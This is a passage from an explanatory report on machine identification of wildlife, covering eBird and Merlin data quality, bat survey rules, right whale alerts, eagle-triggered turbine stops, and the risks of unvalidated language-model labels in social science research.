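Jessie Barry, one of the leaders of the Merlin project, said people would first be able to upload Merlin recordings through eBird's mobile app. Later features would link the two systems more closely, so that Cornell could use what people "hear" with Merlin to monitor bird populations.

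Users can already share a recording directly from Merlin to an eBird checklist, the list of birds from one outing, according to eBird's instructions for adding recordings. They still have to choose the species, and eBird tells them to confirm that they can hear the bird, verify the identification themselves, and not report a bird that only Merlin has identified. An automatic feed would remove this check unless Cornell asked users to confirm each bird before adding it.

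Cornell has not given a start date for the automatic feed or explained how eBird will mark the feed's records. eBird could keep them in a separate dataset, add them to ordinary checklists with a label, or mix them with sightings that people have verified. Mixing them with verified sightings would make the data much harder to use.

Cornell's Barry argues that more data will help scientists understand changes in bird populations, and that research teams who regularly use such data will deal with the quality problems. Merlin could supply a lot of data. TechRadar's *An update to the popular Merlin Bird ID app will turn millions* reports more than 40 million downloads worldwide and over two million monthly users in the United Kingdom, though many of these people probably never submit a checklist.

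Merlin can also detect birds that people tend to miss. Weber told Audubon that Merlin had increased reports of Tennessee Warblers, Blackpoll Warblers and Golden-crowned Kinglets. These birds have high-pitched songs, which people with high-frequency hearing loss cannot hear well, so eBird probably contains too few records of them.

More data will not correct errors that recur for the same species in the same kinds of places. Gregory welcomed the link as long as the identifications are right, but said that wrong ones would be a problem for conservation and that non-experts would not necessarily notice them. The European Bird Census Council, which coordinates bird monitoring across the continent, recommends not using Merlin in official breeding bird surveys.

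Even correct detections could create a false trend. Suppose people record kinglets on 10% of their checklists, and adding Merlin's detections raises this to 15%. Kinglets would seem to have increased by half although their numbers had not changed. Researchers could account for this by analysing the two kinds of record separately or by including the identification method in their model, but only if eBird marks which records came from Merlin.

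Labels would also let researchers use the false-positive models from the previous section, treating Merlin's detections as unconfirmed and verified sightings as confirmed. The verified sightings would need some checking too, since people are more likely to verify birds that are easy to identify.

Keeping the recordings would help even more, because people could review and reprocess them later. But Merlin now seems to save fewer of them. In *A Word About the Merlin App*, a post to a Canadian birding group, Prappas (2026) noted in March that users now had to press a button to save recordings, which the app used to save automatically. Tampa Audubon's *eBird and Merlin Updated* also describes saving as optional. If the automatic feed sends only a species name, place and time, nobody will be able to check those detections afterwards.

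### An audit with invented sightings

Streby and colleagues tested eBird's filters and reviewers by submitting made-up sightings. They created accounts for 196 fictitious birdwatchers, four in each US state except Hawaii. Between January and June 2017, they used each account to submit four to six ordinary lists and then one that included a slightly unexpected bird. One of these birds was a Fox Sparrow in Delaware County, Ohio, on May 9, when the local filter listed the species as expected only until the first week of May.

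The researchers left the records in eBird until January 2020. The table shows what had happened to them.

| | Submitted | Later excluded | Accepted | Not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected species | 19,296 | 1 | 19,295 | 0 |
| Slightly unexpected species | 195 | 102 | 27 | 66 |

eBird accepted every expected record in the analysis. Of the 93 slightly unexpected ones, it accepted 27 (29%), all within two months and without asking the user anything. The other 66 never appeared in the database, either because a reviewer rejected them or because nobody dealt with them. The researchers had expected a quick decision, but 34% of their unexpected records received no apparent attention for months. This was four years before Merlin Sound ID existed, so some reviewers may already have had more records than they could handle.

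The audit shows that eBird's filter would have accepted false records of expected species, but not how many real submissions are false. Streby and colleagues' conclusion that the database almost entirely reflects eBird's own expectations is therefore too strong. The filter also does not create records, so an expected bird that nobody reports does not appear on the map.

The invented lists were also unusually hard to catch. To make each one, the researchers took about 75% of the species from a list that someone had submitted for the same place in the previous few days, so most of those birds were probably there. Without a photo or recording, no reviewer could have told these records from genuine ones.

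The result for unexpected birds has a different weakness. Streby and colleagues treat the 29% as the highest rate at which eBird accepts true sightings just outside its expected range. But these sightings were false, and their notes contained only phrases such as "Saw Well", so reviewers were right to reject them. A real observer could have supplied a photo, a recording or a proper description, and the audit did not test how reviewers treat such evidence.

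The excluded records may matter even more. The University of Toledo's ethics board ordered Streby to destroy all data gathered after the team had sent any email during the review process. The 102 missing records were therefore apparently those for which a reviewer had asked for more information and received an answer, so the analysis leaves out the cases people had examined most carefully. eBird's overall acceptance rate for unexpected records could be anywhere from 14%, if it accepted none of the missing records, to 66%, if it accepted all of them.

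The ethics of the study are also in dispute. Streby and colleagues write that Cornell accused them of misconduct and threatened legal action, and that a university committee later found the ethics board had "made a mistake" in handling the study. They argue that audits of websites normally require deception and that theirs did not involve human research subjects. To limit harm, they entered no bird counts and eventually deleted every record. All of these details come from the critics, three of whom remain anonymous because they fear retaliation.

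In a 2015 paper quoted in the preprint, Cornell researchers wrote that eBird's submission design ensures "all data meet high standards of completeness and accuracy". Project leader Jenna Curtis was more cautious about Merlin's effect, telling Audubon that the team was investigating whether the app was adding bias to the database or removing it.

In their preprint, Streby and colleagues object that eBird's researchers judge observers' skill partly by how many of the expected species they report. By such a measure, a beginner who submitted all of Merlin's suggestions could look like an expert.

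The preprint also explains how a change to the filters could create a false trend. If reviewers reject reports of a bird for years and then add it to the expected list, new records enter the database immediately while the old ones stay out, so the bird seems to have just arrived. The same could happen if Merlin added a species to its list for a region, because reports would increase even if the bird had always been there.

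### Photographs and community agreement

iNaturalist relies on photographs that other people can check. Users upload pictures of all kinds of wildlife and help identify one another's finds. The software suggests names based on the picture and the location. The user can choose one or enter a different name, and the choice counts as the user's own identification.

An observation becomes "research grade" when it has a date, a location and a photo or sound, and more than two-thirds of the people who have identified it agree on the species. Two matching identifications are enough. If the first person accepts the software's suggestion and the second agrees, the record reaches the same grade as one that two experts identified separately.

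This protection depends on how independent the second identification is. Suppose the software gives 100 wrong names, users accept all of them, and a second person reviews each one. If the reviewers catch 90% of the errors, ten false records reach research grade. But if half of the reviewers simply accept the software's name, 55 do, because 50 errors go unchecked and the other reviewers miss five. iNaturalist also stops listing observations as needing identification once they reach research grade, so fewer people are likely to look at them again.

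The same rule of verifying suggestions therefore applies here. In the iNaturalist forum thread *Merlin App Sound ID*, one user advises people to use automatic suggestions, including iNaturalist's, only for identifications they can verify, with help from others if necessary.

Observation.org, a platform based in the Netherlands, can approve some records automatically, using image recognition and approved records from the same area. This leaves its volunteer experts more time for difficult cases. But nearby records do little to prevent mistakes when the software confuses two species that both live in the area.

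eBird uses image recognition in the opposite way, to look for possible mistakes. According to eBird's *Merlin Photo ID in Manage Media*, a model from Merlin checks each photo that people upload through the website and warns them if it might show a different species. It can also catch a photo that someone has attached to the wrong bird. In eBird's example, the software suggests Gray Flycatcher for a picture that the user had labelled as a Dusky Flycatcher.

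Because this check also covers expected species, it can find errors that the range filter misses. Such errors can be common. Streby and colleagues cite a study of two similar South American flycatchers in which up to 71.4% of photos were misidentified in some circumstances. However, species that people find hard to tell apart are often hard for software too, and a confident but wrong warning could lead someone to change a correct identification.

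### How shared data identify the machine

Many records end up in the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), an international service that combines data from museums, research projects and public platforms. A table of records downloaded from GBIF for one species may include museum specimens, eBird sightings and camera-trap detections. The main way to tell them apart is to check the provenance fields, the columns that describe where each record came from.

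Most of these data follow the Darwin Core standard. Camera-trap projects can also use Camtrap DP, a newer format for sharing pictures with details of the cameras and identifications.

| Information | Darwin Core | Camtrap DP |
|---|---|---|
| How someone recorded the animal | "Basis of record", such as human or machine observation | Every record comes from a camera |
| Who or what identified it | "Identified by", normally a person or organisation | "Classification method" (human or machine) and "classified by" |
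| How certain the identification is | A verification status and free-text remarks | "Classification probability" |

In Darwin Core, "machine observation" means that a device such as a camera or sound recorder made the observation, even if an expert identified the animal. A Merlin user's report counts as a human observation because the user was there, even if the name came entirely from the app. Excluding machine observations would therefore remove expert-checked camera-trap records and leave unverified Merlin suggestions in the data.

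Camtrap DP records the device separately from the method of identification, which solves this problem for camera traps. But its fields describe only the most recent identification. When an expert corrects a machine label, the recorded method changes from "machine" to "human", and the original name and score are lost unless the project stores them elsewhere. Researchers need both names to calculate how often the classifier was wrong.

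The "classification probability" field can mislead too, because it may contain a confidence score that nobody has calibrated.

None of these fields clearly identifies the most common case in citizen science, in which software suggests a name and a person accepts it. A useful record would show whether a person identified the animal without help, confirmed the software's suggestion, or did not check it. It would also give the classifier's name and version, the original score, and a link to the photo or sound. For Merlin, the phone model would be worth including because of the differences between devices in Maine.

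Researchers who downloaded data from a citizen-science database may still have records that reviewers have since rejected. According to Streby and colleagues, about 10% of eBird's older content changes each year, and each new deposit at GBIF replaces the previous one. Researchers should therefore keep the exact version they analysed and note the date they downloaded it.

### When database records train the next classifier

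eBird's data also flow back into Merlin. Grant Van Horn, who helped develop the app, explained in Popular Science's *Birders behold* that eBird's records show which species someone is likely to encounter at a given place on a given date. Merlin uses this information to improve its identifications.

A single false record can influence later ones. eBird's Wisconsin advice on Merlin warns that one report of a rare species in the local bar chart can lead the app to treat the bird as more likely than it is. If a reviewer accepts a mistaken report of a rare warbler, Merlin may then suggest that warbler to other people nearby, and their reports would seem to confirm the first one.

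Recordings create a second route for errors. Sounds that people attach to eBird checklists go into Cornell's Macaulay Library, and Cornell uses them to train Merlin. If Merlin misidentifies a bird and the user uploads the recording under the wrong name, the app's mistake can become a training label. This is one reason eBird asks users to identify the birds in their recordings themselves.

Poorly recorded species are at greatest risk. If a species has barely more than the 100 recordings that Merlin needs, 20 wrong ones would make up almost a fifth of its collection, but only 0.2% of a collection of 10,000. Classifier errors are also more likely to follow a pattern than to be random. If they all involve the same similar-sounding bird, training on them can make the next version confuse the two species even more consistently.

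People who accept a classifier's wrong identifications can also make it look more accurate than it is. If it identifies 80 of 100 test recordings correctly, and the people labeling the test accept half of its 20 wrong names, its measured accuracy would be 90%. Hiding the software's suggestions from the labelers, as in validation, would prevent this.

No published test has shown how much of this has happened in Merlin or iNaturalist. Retraining can also improve a classifier, because people correct many of its mistakes and add recordings from places where it had few. The benefit depends on whether developers can separate labels people produced independently from those software suggested, which again requires provenance data.

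### Images of animals that were never there

Generated images are harder for community review to catch. Reviewers can correctly agree on the species in such a picture even though the animal never existed. A range filter will also pass the image if the species is common in the area.

Hawking (2026), in *Can AI Ruin Something as Innocent as Birdwatching?*, reports on a published letter in which researchers at Cornell and Manchester Metropolitan University warn that databases could become less useful if they contain many images from generative AI. Both AI-enhanced pictures and fully artificial ones are appearing more often on large platforms. Moderators have found several, but the researchers do not know how common they are because many may go unnoticed.

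Enhanced photos are probably the more likely problem among honest users. Someone may photograph a distant bird and use AI to sharpen the blurred picture. The software can invent details of the feathers or beak, and an expert may need those details to tell two similar species apart. eBird tells users not to use AI to enhance photos or to replace, remove or generate parts of them.

Such a rule depends on people following it or moderators noticing when they don't. For an important record, a reviewer can ask for the original file and other pictures from the same moment. An enhanced photo usually has an unedited original, so this check should expose most honest mistakes. It protects less against fraud, since someone who can generate one convincing picture can also generate several and add a false date and location.

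## When a detection triggers a legal rule or an immediate action

A recording of an endangered bat can change a construction project, a whale's call can lead the US government to ask ships to slow down, and a camera that recognises an eagle can stop a wind turbine. The people who run these systems have to decide how certain an identification must be before anyone acts on it, and that depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

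### How certain to be before acting

Let p be the probability that the animal is present, C_FP the cost of acting when it is absent, and C_FN the cost of doing nothing when it is present. Acting has an average cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and doing nothing has an average cost of p × C_FN. Acting is therefore the better choice when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose that missing an eagle is 50 times as bad as stopping a turbine needlessly. The turbine should then stop whenever the probability of an eagle is above 1/51, or about 2%. Close to that threshold, 49 out of 50 stops would be needless, but stopping would still be the right decision. The threshold would be 50% if both mistakes were equally bad, and would reach 90% only if a needless action were nine times as bad as a missed animal. A threshold chosen for 90% precision would therefore be far too strict for the turbine.

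Applying the rule requires a calibrated probability rather than a raw confidence score, and that probability depends on how common the animal is. For example, a camera system might recognise 95% of eagles and mistake 5% of other large birds for eagles. At a site where one large bird in ten is an eagle, an eagle identification has a 68% chance of being correct, which would justify a stop. At a site where only one in 1,000 is an eagle, the chance is 1.9%, just below the limit, so the same identification would not justify a stop.

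C_FN should include only the harm that acting would prevent. If turbines often stop too late and a stop prevents only half of the expected harm, a missed eagle counts as 25 needless stops instead of 50, and the limit rises to 3.8%. People will disagree about this ratio because eagles have no market price, but writing it down at least makes the disagreement explicit.

Often a person can check the detection before deciding whether to act. If the check is reliable and quick enough, it is worthwhile when it costs less than both the expected cost of acting at once, (1 − p) × C_FP, and the expected cost of ignoring the detection, p × C_FN. If a needless action costs 1, a missed animal 50 and a check 0.1, checking is the best choice for detections with a probability between 0.2% and 90%. Below that range it is better to ignore the detection, and above it to act at once. A check has little value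 if the animal could die before anyone looks at the screen.

### Recordings of endangered bats

A developer who wants to clear woodland in the eastern United States may have to find out whether protected bats live there. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Range-wide Indiana Bat and Northern Long-Eared Bat Survey Guidelines* (2026) cover two endangered species and the tricolored bat, which the agency proposed in 2022 to list as endangered. White-nose syndrome, a fungal disease, has made some of these bats so rare that surveyors seldom catch them in nets, so sound recording has become more attractive.

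The surveys are voluntary, since a developer can instead assume that the bats are present. Anyone who uses sound to show that the bats are probably absent has to record from sunset to sunrise. Each 123 acres of habitat requires at least 10 detector-nights (one detector running for one night) for Indiana bats and 14 for the other two species. The surveyor must repeat nights with bad weather and may have to repeat a night with no bat calls, because a silent recording can mean the detector was broken or badly placed.

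Software then identifies the species in each sound file. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Automated Acoustic Bat ID Software Programs* lists three approved programs as of March 2026: BCID, Kaleidoscope Pro and SonoBat. Surveyors must name their program in advance and cannot change it later, which stops them from trying several and reporting only the results from one that found no protected bats.

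**Testing whether a rare bat was present.** When hundreds of common bats fly past a microphone, the software will mislabel a few of them as a rare species. The programs therefore run a statistical test for each site and night, comparing the number of files labelled as the rare species with the number that misidentified calls from other bats would normally produce. The result is a p-value, the chance of getting at least that many labels if the rare bat were absent. A p-value of 0.05 or less counts as evidence of presence.

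As a simplified example, suppose the software mislabels 2% of eastern red bat files as northern long-eared bats, and a night's recording contains 300 red bat files. That gives six false labels on average. Chance alone would produce 11 or more on only about 4% of such nights, so a night needs at least 11 labels to pass the test. If a real northern long-eared bat adds three correct labels, the total will be around nine, and the test will usually miss it.

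A p-value above 0.05 means that mistakes could explain the labels, not that the bat is absent. It is also not the probability that the bat is present, so comparing it with the limit from the cost rule is not valid.

Hopp, Solick and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum likelihood estimators are ineffective for acoustic detection of rare bat species*, built artificial nights from 1,120 recordings of nine known species. They used only files that the software had already identified correctly, so any failure came from the maximum likelihood test. Kaleidoscope Pro and SonoBat both missed every species when a night contained only one file of it. The programs typically needed eight to ten files of a northern long-eared or Indiana bat in one night before the test reported the species as present.

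The researchers then considered Fort Drum, a military base in New York with years of bat recordings. After white-nose syndrome arrived, northern long-eared bats made up about 0.3% of the recordings there, and detectors recorded an average of 73 bat files a night. That is one northern long-eared bat file every four or five nights, far fewer than the test needs. Hopp and colleagues warn that the exact numbers depend on the local mix of species and the software version.

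*Second Guessing the Maximum Likelihood Estimator Values for Bat Surveys* examined 4,873 site-nights from 2020 and 2021. When the software labelled some files as an endangered bat but the maximum likelihood test was not significant, there were usually fewer than 15 such files, few enough for a person to check them all.

In simulations, Irvine, Banner and colleagues (2022, *Statistical assessment on determining local presence of rare bat species*) found that the test typically gave the right answer less than 60% of the time when the bat was present and more than 85% of the time when it was absent. The lower accuracy when the bat is present is a problem for an endangered species, because a missed bat is usually the more serious mistake. A multi-species model of the kind described earlier did as well or better. It also estimates the probability that the bat is present, which the cost rule requires.

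The agency has since changed its rule. The table compares the new version with the one in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Species Survey Guidelines* (2024).

| Result for one site and night | 2024 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| No files labelled as a protected bat | No further action | No further action |
| Some labelled files, p-value above 0.05 | No further action | Assume presence or have an expert review the files |
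| Some labelled files, p-value of 0.05 or less | Assume presence or have an expert review the files | Assume presence or have an expert review the files |

A single labelled file is now enough to require a decision. The agency explains on its software page that, in its own tests, the p-value was unreliable for rare bats with fewer than 15 files in a night.

The new rule will produce many more false alarms, and a field study shows how many there can be. Roby and Jordan (2024), in *Importance of Manually Vetting Acoustic Bat Call Files*, recorded bats at 12 sites in eastern North Carolina, outside the known range of the northern long-eared bat. They also caught 94 bats of seven species in fine nets, and none were northern long-eared bats.

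Kaleidoscope Pro assigned a species to 18,135 files and labelled 201 of them, about 1%, as the endangered northern long-eared bat. Its statistical test indicated that the species was present at three of the 12 sites. When an expert checked the 201 files, 136 appeared to be eastern red bats, 47 were southeastern myotis (a close relative of the northern long-eared bat), and 18 were too poor to identify. Anyone relying on the software and its test would have wrongly recorded the northern long-eared bat at those three sites.

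Each of the 12 sites had at least one of the 201 files, so all 12 would need a review under the 2026 rule. A developer who declined to pay for the reviews would have to treat all 12 sites as occupied. Sites where the team caught southeastern myotis had an average of about 30 false labels, compared with about four at the other sites.

The location, the empty nets and the expert's identification all suggest that the bat was absent. Roby and Jordan acknowledge, however, that manual identification can be wrong too, and five nights of netting cannot prove absence. They tested an older version of one program, so the error rate may be different now.

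The reviewer must have several years' experience identifying bat calls and submit a résumé with the survey report. Bat calls are too high for people to hear, so the reviewer identifies them mainly from their shape on a spectrogram, which can be ambiguous. The calls of Indiana bats and little brown bats overlap so much that SonoBat has a label for files that could be either, and surveyors must treat these files as possible Indiana bats.

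The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service prefers reviewers to accept the software's label unless they can clearly justify why the call could not belong to the protected species. This puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to reject a detection and offsets a conflict of interest, since the developer who pays for the survey usually hopes for a negative result. The surveyor must report within 30 days and keep the original recordings for five years so the agency can check them.

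Confirming that a bat species is present takes much less work than ruling it out, because one convincing file is enough. If none of the files labelled as that species is convincing, users of Kaleidoscope Pro or BCID must also check the other files with calls in the same pitch range, including those the software could not identify. In a survey like Roby and Jordan's, which produced 19,272 files of bat calls, they could have to check thousands.

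If the software labels no recordings as a protected bat, no one has to review any of them, so some bats will still be missed. Hopp and colleagues cite tests in which the programs recognised between 38% and 52% of northern long-eared bat recordings. If a survey records a bat only three times and the errors are independent, the software has an 11–24% chance of missing all three recordings. Those tests used clear recordings, and ordinary survey recordings may be harder to identify.

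The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Testing Procedures, Performance Criteria and Approval Process for Automated Acoustic Bat ID* (2019) reflects the same concern about missed bats. Testers draw ten random sets of files from a library of more than 2,500. They run each set through the program once complete, once without Indiana bats and once without northern long-eared bats. To be approved for a species, a program must report it in all 20 runs that contain it and may wrongly report it in at most two of the ten that do not.

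The agency chose these limits to reduce harm to bats from missed detections while avoiding needless restrictions on public and private activities. It had set no limit on false positives in its earlier tests.

A program that misses the species 14% of the time would still get 20 correct results out of 20 about once in 20 attempts, so a perfect score is limited evidence of accuracy. The limit on false positives is also high. If a program wrongly reported a bat on 20% of nights in the field, and the errors were independent, a site without the bat would have a 96% chance of at least one false report in 14 detector-nights. Real error rates may be much lower, because the test sets are designed to mix similar species that seldom live in the same place. Still, an approved program can produce results that people should review before accepting.

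If the survey establishes that a protected bat is present, the developer has to work out with the agency how to avoid or reduce the harm. The finding can also affect later projects nearby. The agency treats Indiana bats as already present within 2.5 miles of a summer record, an area of about 20 square miles, and later projects in that area generally cannot use a new survey to show otherwise. For the other two species, the distance is 1.5 miles.

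A false positive is hard to undo. Under the guidelines, further surveys cannot reverse a positive result, and catching no bats in nets does not cancel an acoustic detection. A developer who doubts the software's label has to challenge it during the review.

The agency sets the amount of recording to give 90% confidence in a negative result. If the bat lives at 30% of the surveyed sites and the surveys find it at 90% of those, about 4% of the sites with a negative result still have the bat. A negative result is normally valid for five years, and the trees at these sites may be gone by the time it expires.

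The legal consequences of a detection may be weakening. *West Coast Fox, Three Fish One Step Closer to Endangered Species Act* (2026), from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group that opposes the change, reports that the Trump administration announced a final rule in July that attempts to remove nearly all habitat protections for endangered species. If the rule survives, a confirmed detection of an endangered bat could place fewer limits on the use of the surrounding forest, so a false positive would do less harm to developers.

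### Right whale calls and ship speeds

Ships kill and injure North Atlantic right whales, which migrate along the busy east coast of North America. *Glider Surveillance for Near-Real-Time Detection and Spatial Management* lists 41 known deaths, 39 serious injuries and 71 lesser injuries or illnesses from all causes between 2017 and 2024. Only about a third of right whale deaths are thought to be discovered, so the true number of deaths may be around 120.

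Buoys and underwater gliders listen for right whales and send information ashore while the animals may still be nearby. In January 2026, a buoy off Savannah, Georgia, detected a right whale for the first time after two years in the water. Mark Baumgartner, a senior scientist at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, saw but did not hear two calls of about two seconds each, which appeared as small upward curves on a graph of pitch against time. Soon afterwards, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) declared a "slow zone" and alerted ships (Saving Seafood, 2026).

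NOAA asks ships to go around a slow zone or travel through it at 10 knots (about 19 kilometres an hour) or less, but compliance is voluntary. For example, after buoys detected whales off Virginia and in Cape Cod Bay on December 21, both slow zones remained in effect until January 5 (*Two Right Whale Slow Zone Extensions*, 2025).

An analyst can prevent a mistaken slow-zone notice by spending a few minutes checking the whale call, and the wait adds little risk when the zone will last for two weeks. One of the zones in *New Right Whale Slow Zone* (2026) measures about 30 nautical miles from north to south. A ship that normally travels at 20 knots takes 90 minutes to cross it, and slowing to 10 knots adds another 90. If ten ships a day complied for 15 days, one mistaken notice would delay them by 225 hours in total.

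Captains can ignore the request, and may do so if the notices are often wrong. This is another reason to have someone check each detection, and C_FP should include the loss of trust as well as the lost time.

Reviewing detections cannot reveal a whale that stays silent, calls beyond the buoy's range or is drowned out by noise. Keeping the notice in force after a detection gives some protection, because a whale may stay nearby for days without calling again. But it may also leave within hours, and ships then slow down unnecessarily even though the detection was correct.

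The main protection against missed whales does not depend on detection at all. According to the January 2026 notice, most vessels 65 feet (20 metres) or longer must keep to 10 knots in certain areas every year:

| Area | Mandatory speed limit |
|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic | November 1 to April 30 |
| Southeast | November 15 to April 15 |
| Cape Cod Bay | January 1 to May 15 |

These limits apply whether or not anyone has heard a whale. They slow many ships on days when no whale is near, but they also protect whales that are silent. The acoustic alerts are most useful outside the places and dates the limits cover, where a whale may get no protection from either measure if the detector misses its call.

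Ships also have to receive the alert in time. NOAA Fisheries' *Messaging Mariners in Real Time* (2026) describes a network that sends messages about right whales through the Automatic Identification System, a radio system that ships already use to navigate safely. Faster messages make correct detections more useful, but they also mean that false alerts reach ships sooner.

### Cameras that stop wind turbines

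An eagle flying at 15 metres a second covers 900 metres in a minute, and a turbine needs time to slow down, so an expert can't check a photograph first. At the Top of the World wind farm in Wyoming, a camera system called IdentiFlight therefore identifies eagles and triggers turbine stops automatically, which engineers call automated curtailment.

This is practical because a single stop loses little electricity. If a 3-megawatt turbine running at full power stops for three minutes, it loses 150 kilowatt-hours, about as much electricity as an average American home uses in five days. But the losses add up over many stops, and the system at Top of the World markedly increased the number of stops.

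The ratio of 50 to 1 in the earlier example can make sense even if most eagles fly past turbines unharmed. Suppose that a moving turbine would kill one in 1,000 of the eagles that the system misses, and that people consider a dead eagle 50,000 times as bad as a needless stop. On average, each missed eagle is then as bad as 50 needless stops. If the risk of collision were ten times lower, the ratio would fall to 5, and the turbine should stop only when the probability of an eagle is above 17%. An eagle's distance and direction of flight therefore matter as well as the certainty of the identification.

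McClure, Rolek and colleagues (2021), in *Eagle fatalities are reduced by automated curtailment of wind turbines*, compared eagle deaths before and after the camera system began working at one wind farm, and did the same for a nearby wind farm without it. After correcting for carcasses that searchers had probably missed, they estimated that deaths fell by 63% at the site with cameras and rose by 113% at the other.

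Combining these figures gives an estimated death rate 82% lower than it would have been without the system, with a 95% interval of 75% to 89%. The calculation assumes that deaths at the first site would otherwise have risen by the same 113%, to 213% of their original level. They instead fell to 37% of that level, which is 17% of the number expected without the system.

Manuela Huso and Daniel Dalthorp disputed this result in *Reanalysis indicates little evidence of reduction in eagle mortality rate* (2023), arguing that statistical errors had made the effect look larger and more certain than it was. They also could not see why the original analysis left out seven of the 42 reported eagle deaths. They agreed that automatic stops could save eagles in theory, but said that a proper test would need several more years of data from several places.

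The original team replied in *Reanalysis ignores pertinent data, includes inappropriate observations* (McClure, Rolek and colleagues, 2023) that the critics had left out relevant data. They added the comparison site to the critics' analysis, separated "before" from "after" using the dates they had originally chosen, and found what they called meaningful support for the system.

They also pointed to a newer analysis they had published, *Confirmation that eagle fatalities can be reduced by automated curtailment*, which used more data and better methods. Its results are less dramatic:

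| | Change in eagle deaths per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Site with cameras | 2.85 fewer | 5.70 fewer to 0.67 more |
| Comparison site | 2.26 more | 1.77 fewer to 7.37 more |
| Difference between the sites | 4.91 fewer | 11.27 fewer to 0.27 more |

The team estimated a 97% probability that the death rate had fallen at the site with cameras relative to the comparison site. This is good evidence that the system helped, but the benefit could be anywhere from almost nothing to 11 eagles a year. Nearly half of the estimated difference comes from the increase at the comparison site. If deaths rose there for a local reason, such as a change in prey, the true benefit is smaller. With only one site of each kind, the team cannot rule this out.

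The 82% figure is therefore a poor guide to results at other wind farms. The newer analysis is more credible, partly because its wide intervals reflect how few eagles die at any one site in a year. McClure and colleagues call for tests at other sites and with other species.

Counting deaths can reveal failures that measuring the classifier alone would not. A classifier could recognise nearly every eagle, but the system would still save few of them if the turbines stopped too slowly. However, the count does not show whether the camera missed the eagles that died, the software misidentified them, or the blades were still turning. To fix the problem, an operator would also need to know how often each of these happens.

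### What can be checked, and what can be undone

The three systems differ most in how much time they leave for review and how long a wrong decision lasts.

| | Protected bats | Right whales | Eagles at turbines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | One file labelled as a protected bat | Whale calls picked up by a buoy | An eagle identified by a camera |
| Review before action | An expert, unless the developer accepts the label | At Savannah, a scientist who looked at the calls | None |
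| Time available | Weeks | Short, because whales and ships keep moving | Seconds |
| Who pays for a false positive | The developer and possibly later projects nearby | Shipping companies whose vessels slow down | The wind farm |
| How long a false positive lasts | No fixed end, and new surveys cannot reverse it | About two weeks | Minutes |

Bat surveys allow the most time for review, and their false positives have the longest-lasting effects, so careful checking is easy to justify. The effect of an unnecessary turbine stop ends when the blades start turning again, so the operator can accept hundreds of such stops. It would be a mistake to raise the threshold just because most stops are unnecessary.

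In all three cases, the worst result of a false negative is the death of an animal, whereas the people who pay for false positives often have some control over the system. A developer chooses the surveyor, and a wind company might prefer a setting that stops its turbines less often. The bat rules limit this influence by fixing the software and its settings in advance. Wind companies also have some legal reason to avoid false negatives because, as Huso and Dalthorp note, they may face prosecution when protected species die.

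Missed animals are also harder to discover than false alarms, because they produce no alert to check. Searchers at a wind farm can find some of the dead eagles and estimate how many they overlooked, but most dead right whales are never found. After a forest is cleared, there may be no way to learn that bats once lived there. To measure recall, operators can have an expert search a random sample of sound or video from periods without an alert.

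## What the ecological experience shows about unchecked machine labels

Social scientists also have more material than they can read. Many now use language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, to sort speeches, essays or news reports into categories. They then analyse the labels much as ecologists analyse detections. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers that tested this practice or gave advice on it. Eighty-five recommended it under at least some conditions, and 48 of those disregarded validation. Much of what ecologists have learned about wildlife classifiers applies to these labels too.

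### Errors that follow a pattern

Random labelling errors usually weaken an estimated relationship, but systematic errors can reverse it. In one case, a classifier's mistakes made a farmland bird appear to prefer woods.

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) shows the same effect in a simulated drug study. Three imaginary AI annotators label 10,000 patient records according to whether the patient had a bad reaction. A statistical model then estimates how much a new drug raises the risk compared with an older one. The true effect is 1.0 on the log-odds scale.

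| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random, in 15% of records | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug but 1% of those to the old one | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug but 30% of those to the old one | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gave the estimate closest to the truth, though only narrowly. The other two made the drug look much safer or much more dangerous than it was.

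Yang and Wang also had eight language models relabel data from two published studies. One was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 American pupils, where the estimated effect was 0.44 using human graders' scores and between 0.19 and 0.35 using the models' scores. The model whose scores agreed best with the graders' did not produce the estimate closest to 0.44. The other study had found that Russian state television tended to credit officials for good economic news. Labels from two of the eight models led to the opposite conclusion.

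*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) warns that changing models halfway through a project could reverse a team's findings even if its analysis stays the same. In wildlife monitoring, a new version of a classifier can likewise create a false trend.

### Accuracy per item and accuracy of the estimate

The camera-trap classifiers that Lonsinger and colleagues tested had high overall success but gave wrong occupancy estimates. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) similarly warns that estimates from annotated text can be biased even when accuracy and agreement between annotators are high.

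To measure how often this happens, Baumann and colleagues had 18 language models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science, then used the 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The conclusions differed from those based on human labels about 31% of the time with the best models and about half the time with small ones. In most of these errors, the analysis missed a real effect. The type of task accounted for 21% of the variation in risk that the researchers could explain, and the model's labelling performance accounted for only 8%.

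In the 31% figure, a conclusion counted as wrong if its result crossed the threshold for statistical significance, so a small change in a borderline result could count as an error. Error rates approached 70% for results near that threshold. The figure does not mean that a third of the findings pointed in the wrong direction.

An ecologist using a wildlife classifier can choose a threshold and a software version, but someone using a language model can also reword the instructions without limit. By choosing among the models and a few versions of the instructions, Baumann and colleagues could produce a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect and reverse 68.3% of the real differences. The wording explained less than 1% of the variation in accidental errors, so the main danger is that someone tries several versions and reports the one they like. American bat surveyors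 have to name their software in advance for this reason. Baumann and colleagues likewise recommend that researchers register their model and instructions before they start.

### Rare classes

Suppose a company uses a model to search a million messages for threats, and 200 of the messages contain one. The model finds 90% of the threats and wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000. It will flag 180 real threats and about 1,000 harmless messages. Its accuracy is 99.9%, but counting its labels would make threats seem almost six times as common as they are.

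The same arithmetic applies to messages and birdsong. Resemblance matters as well as rarity, as the confusion over Grant's gazelles showed. In text, a rare category that closely resembles a common one, as real threats can resemble jokes about violence, is probably at similar risk of being mislabeled.

### Correcting a total with a small random sample

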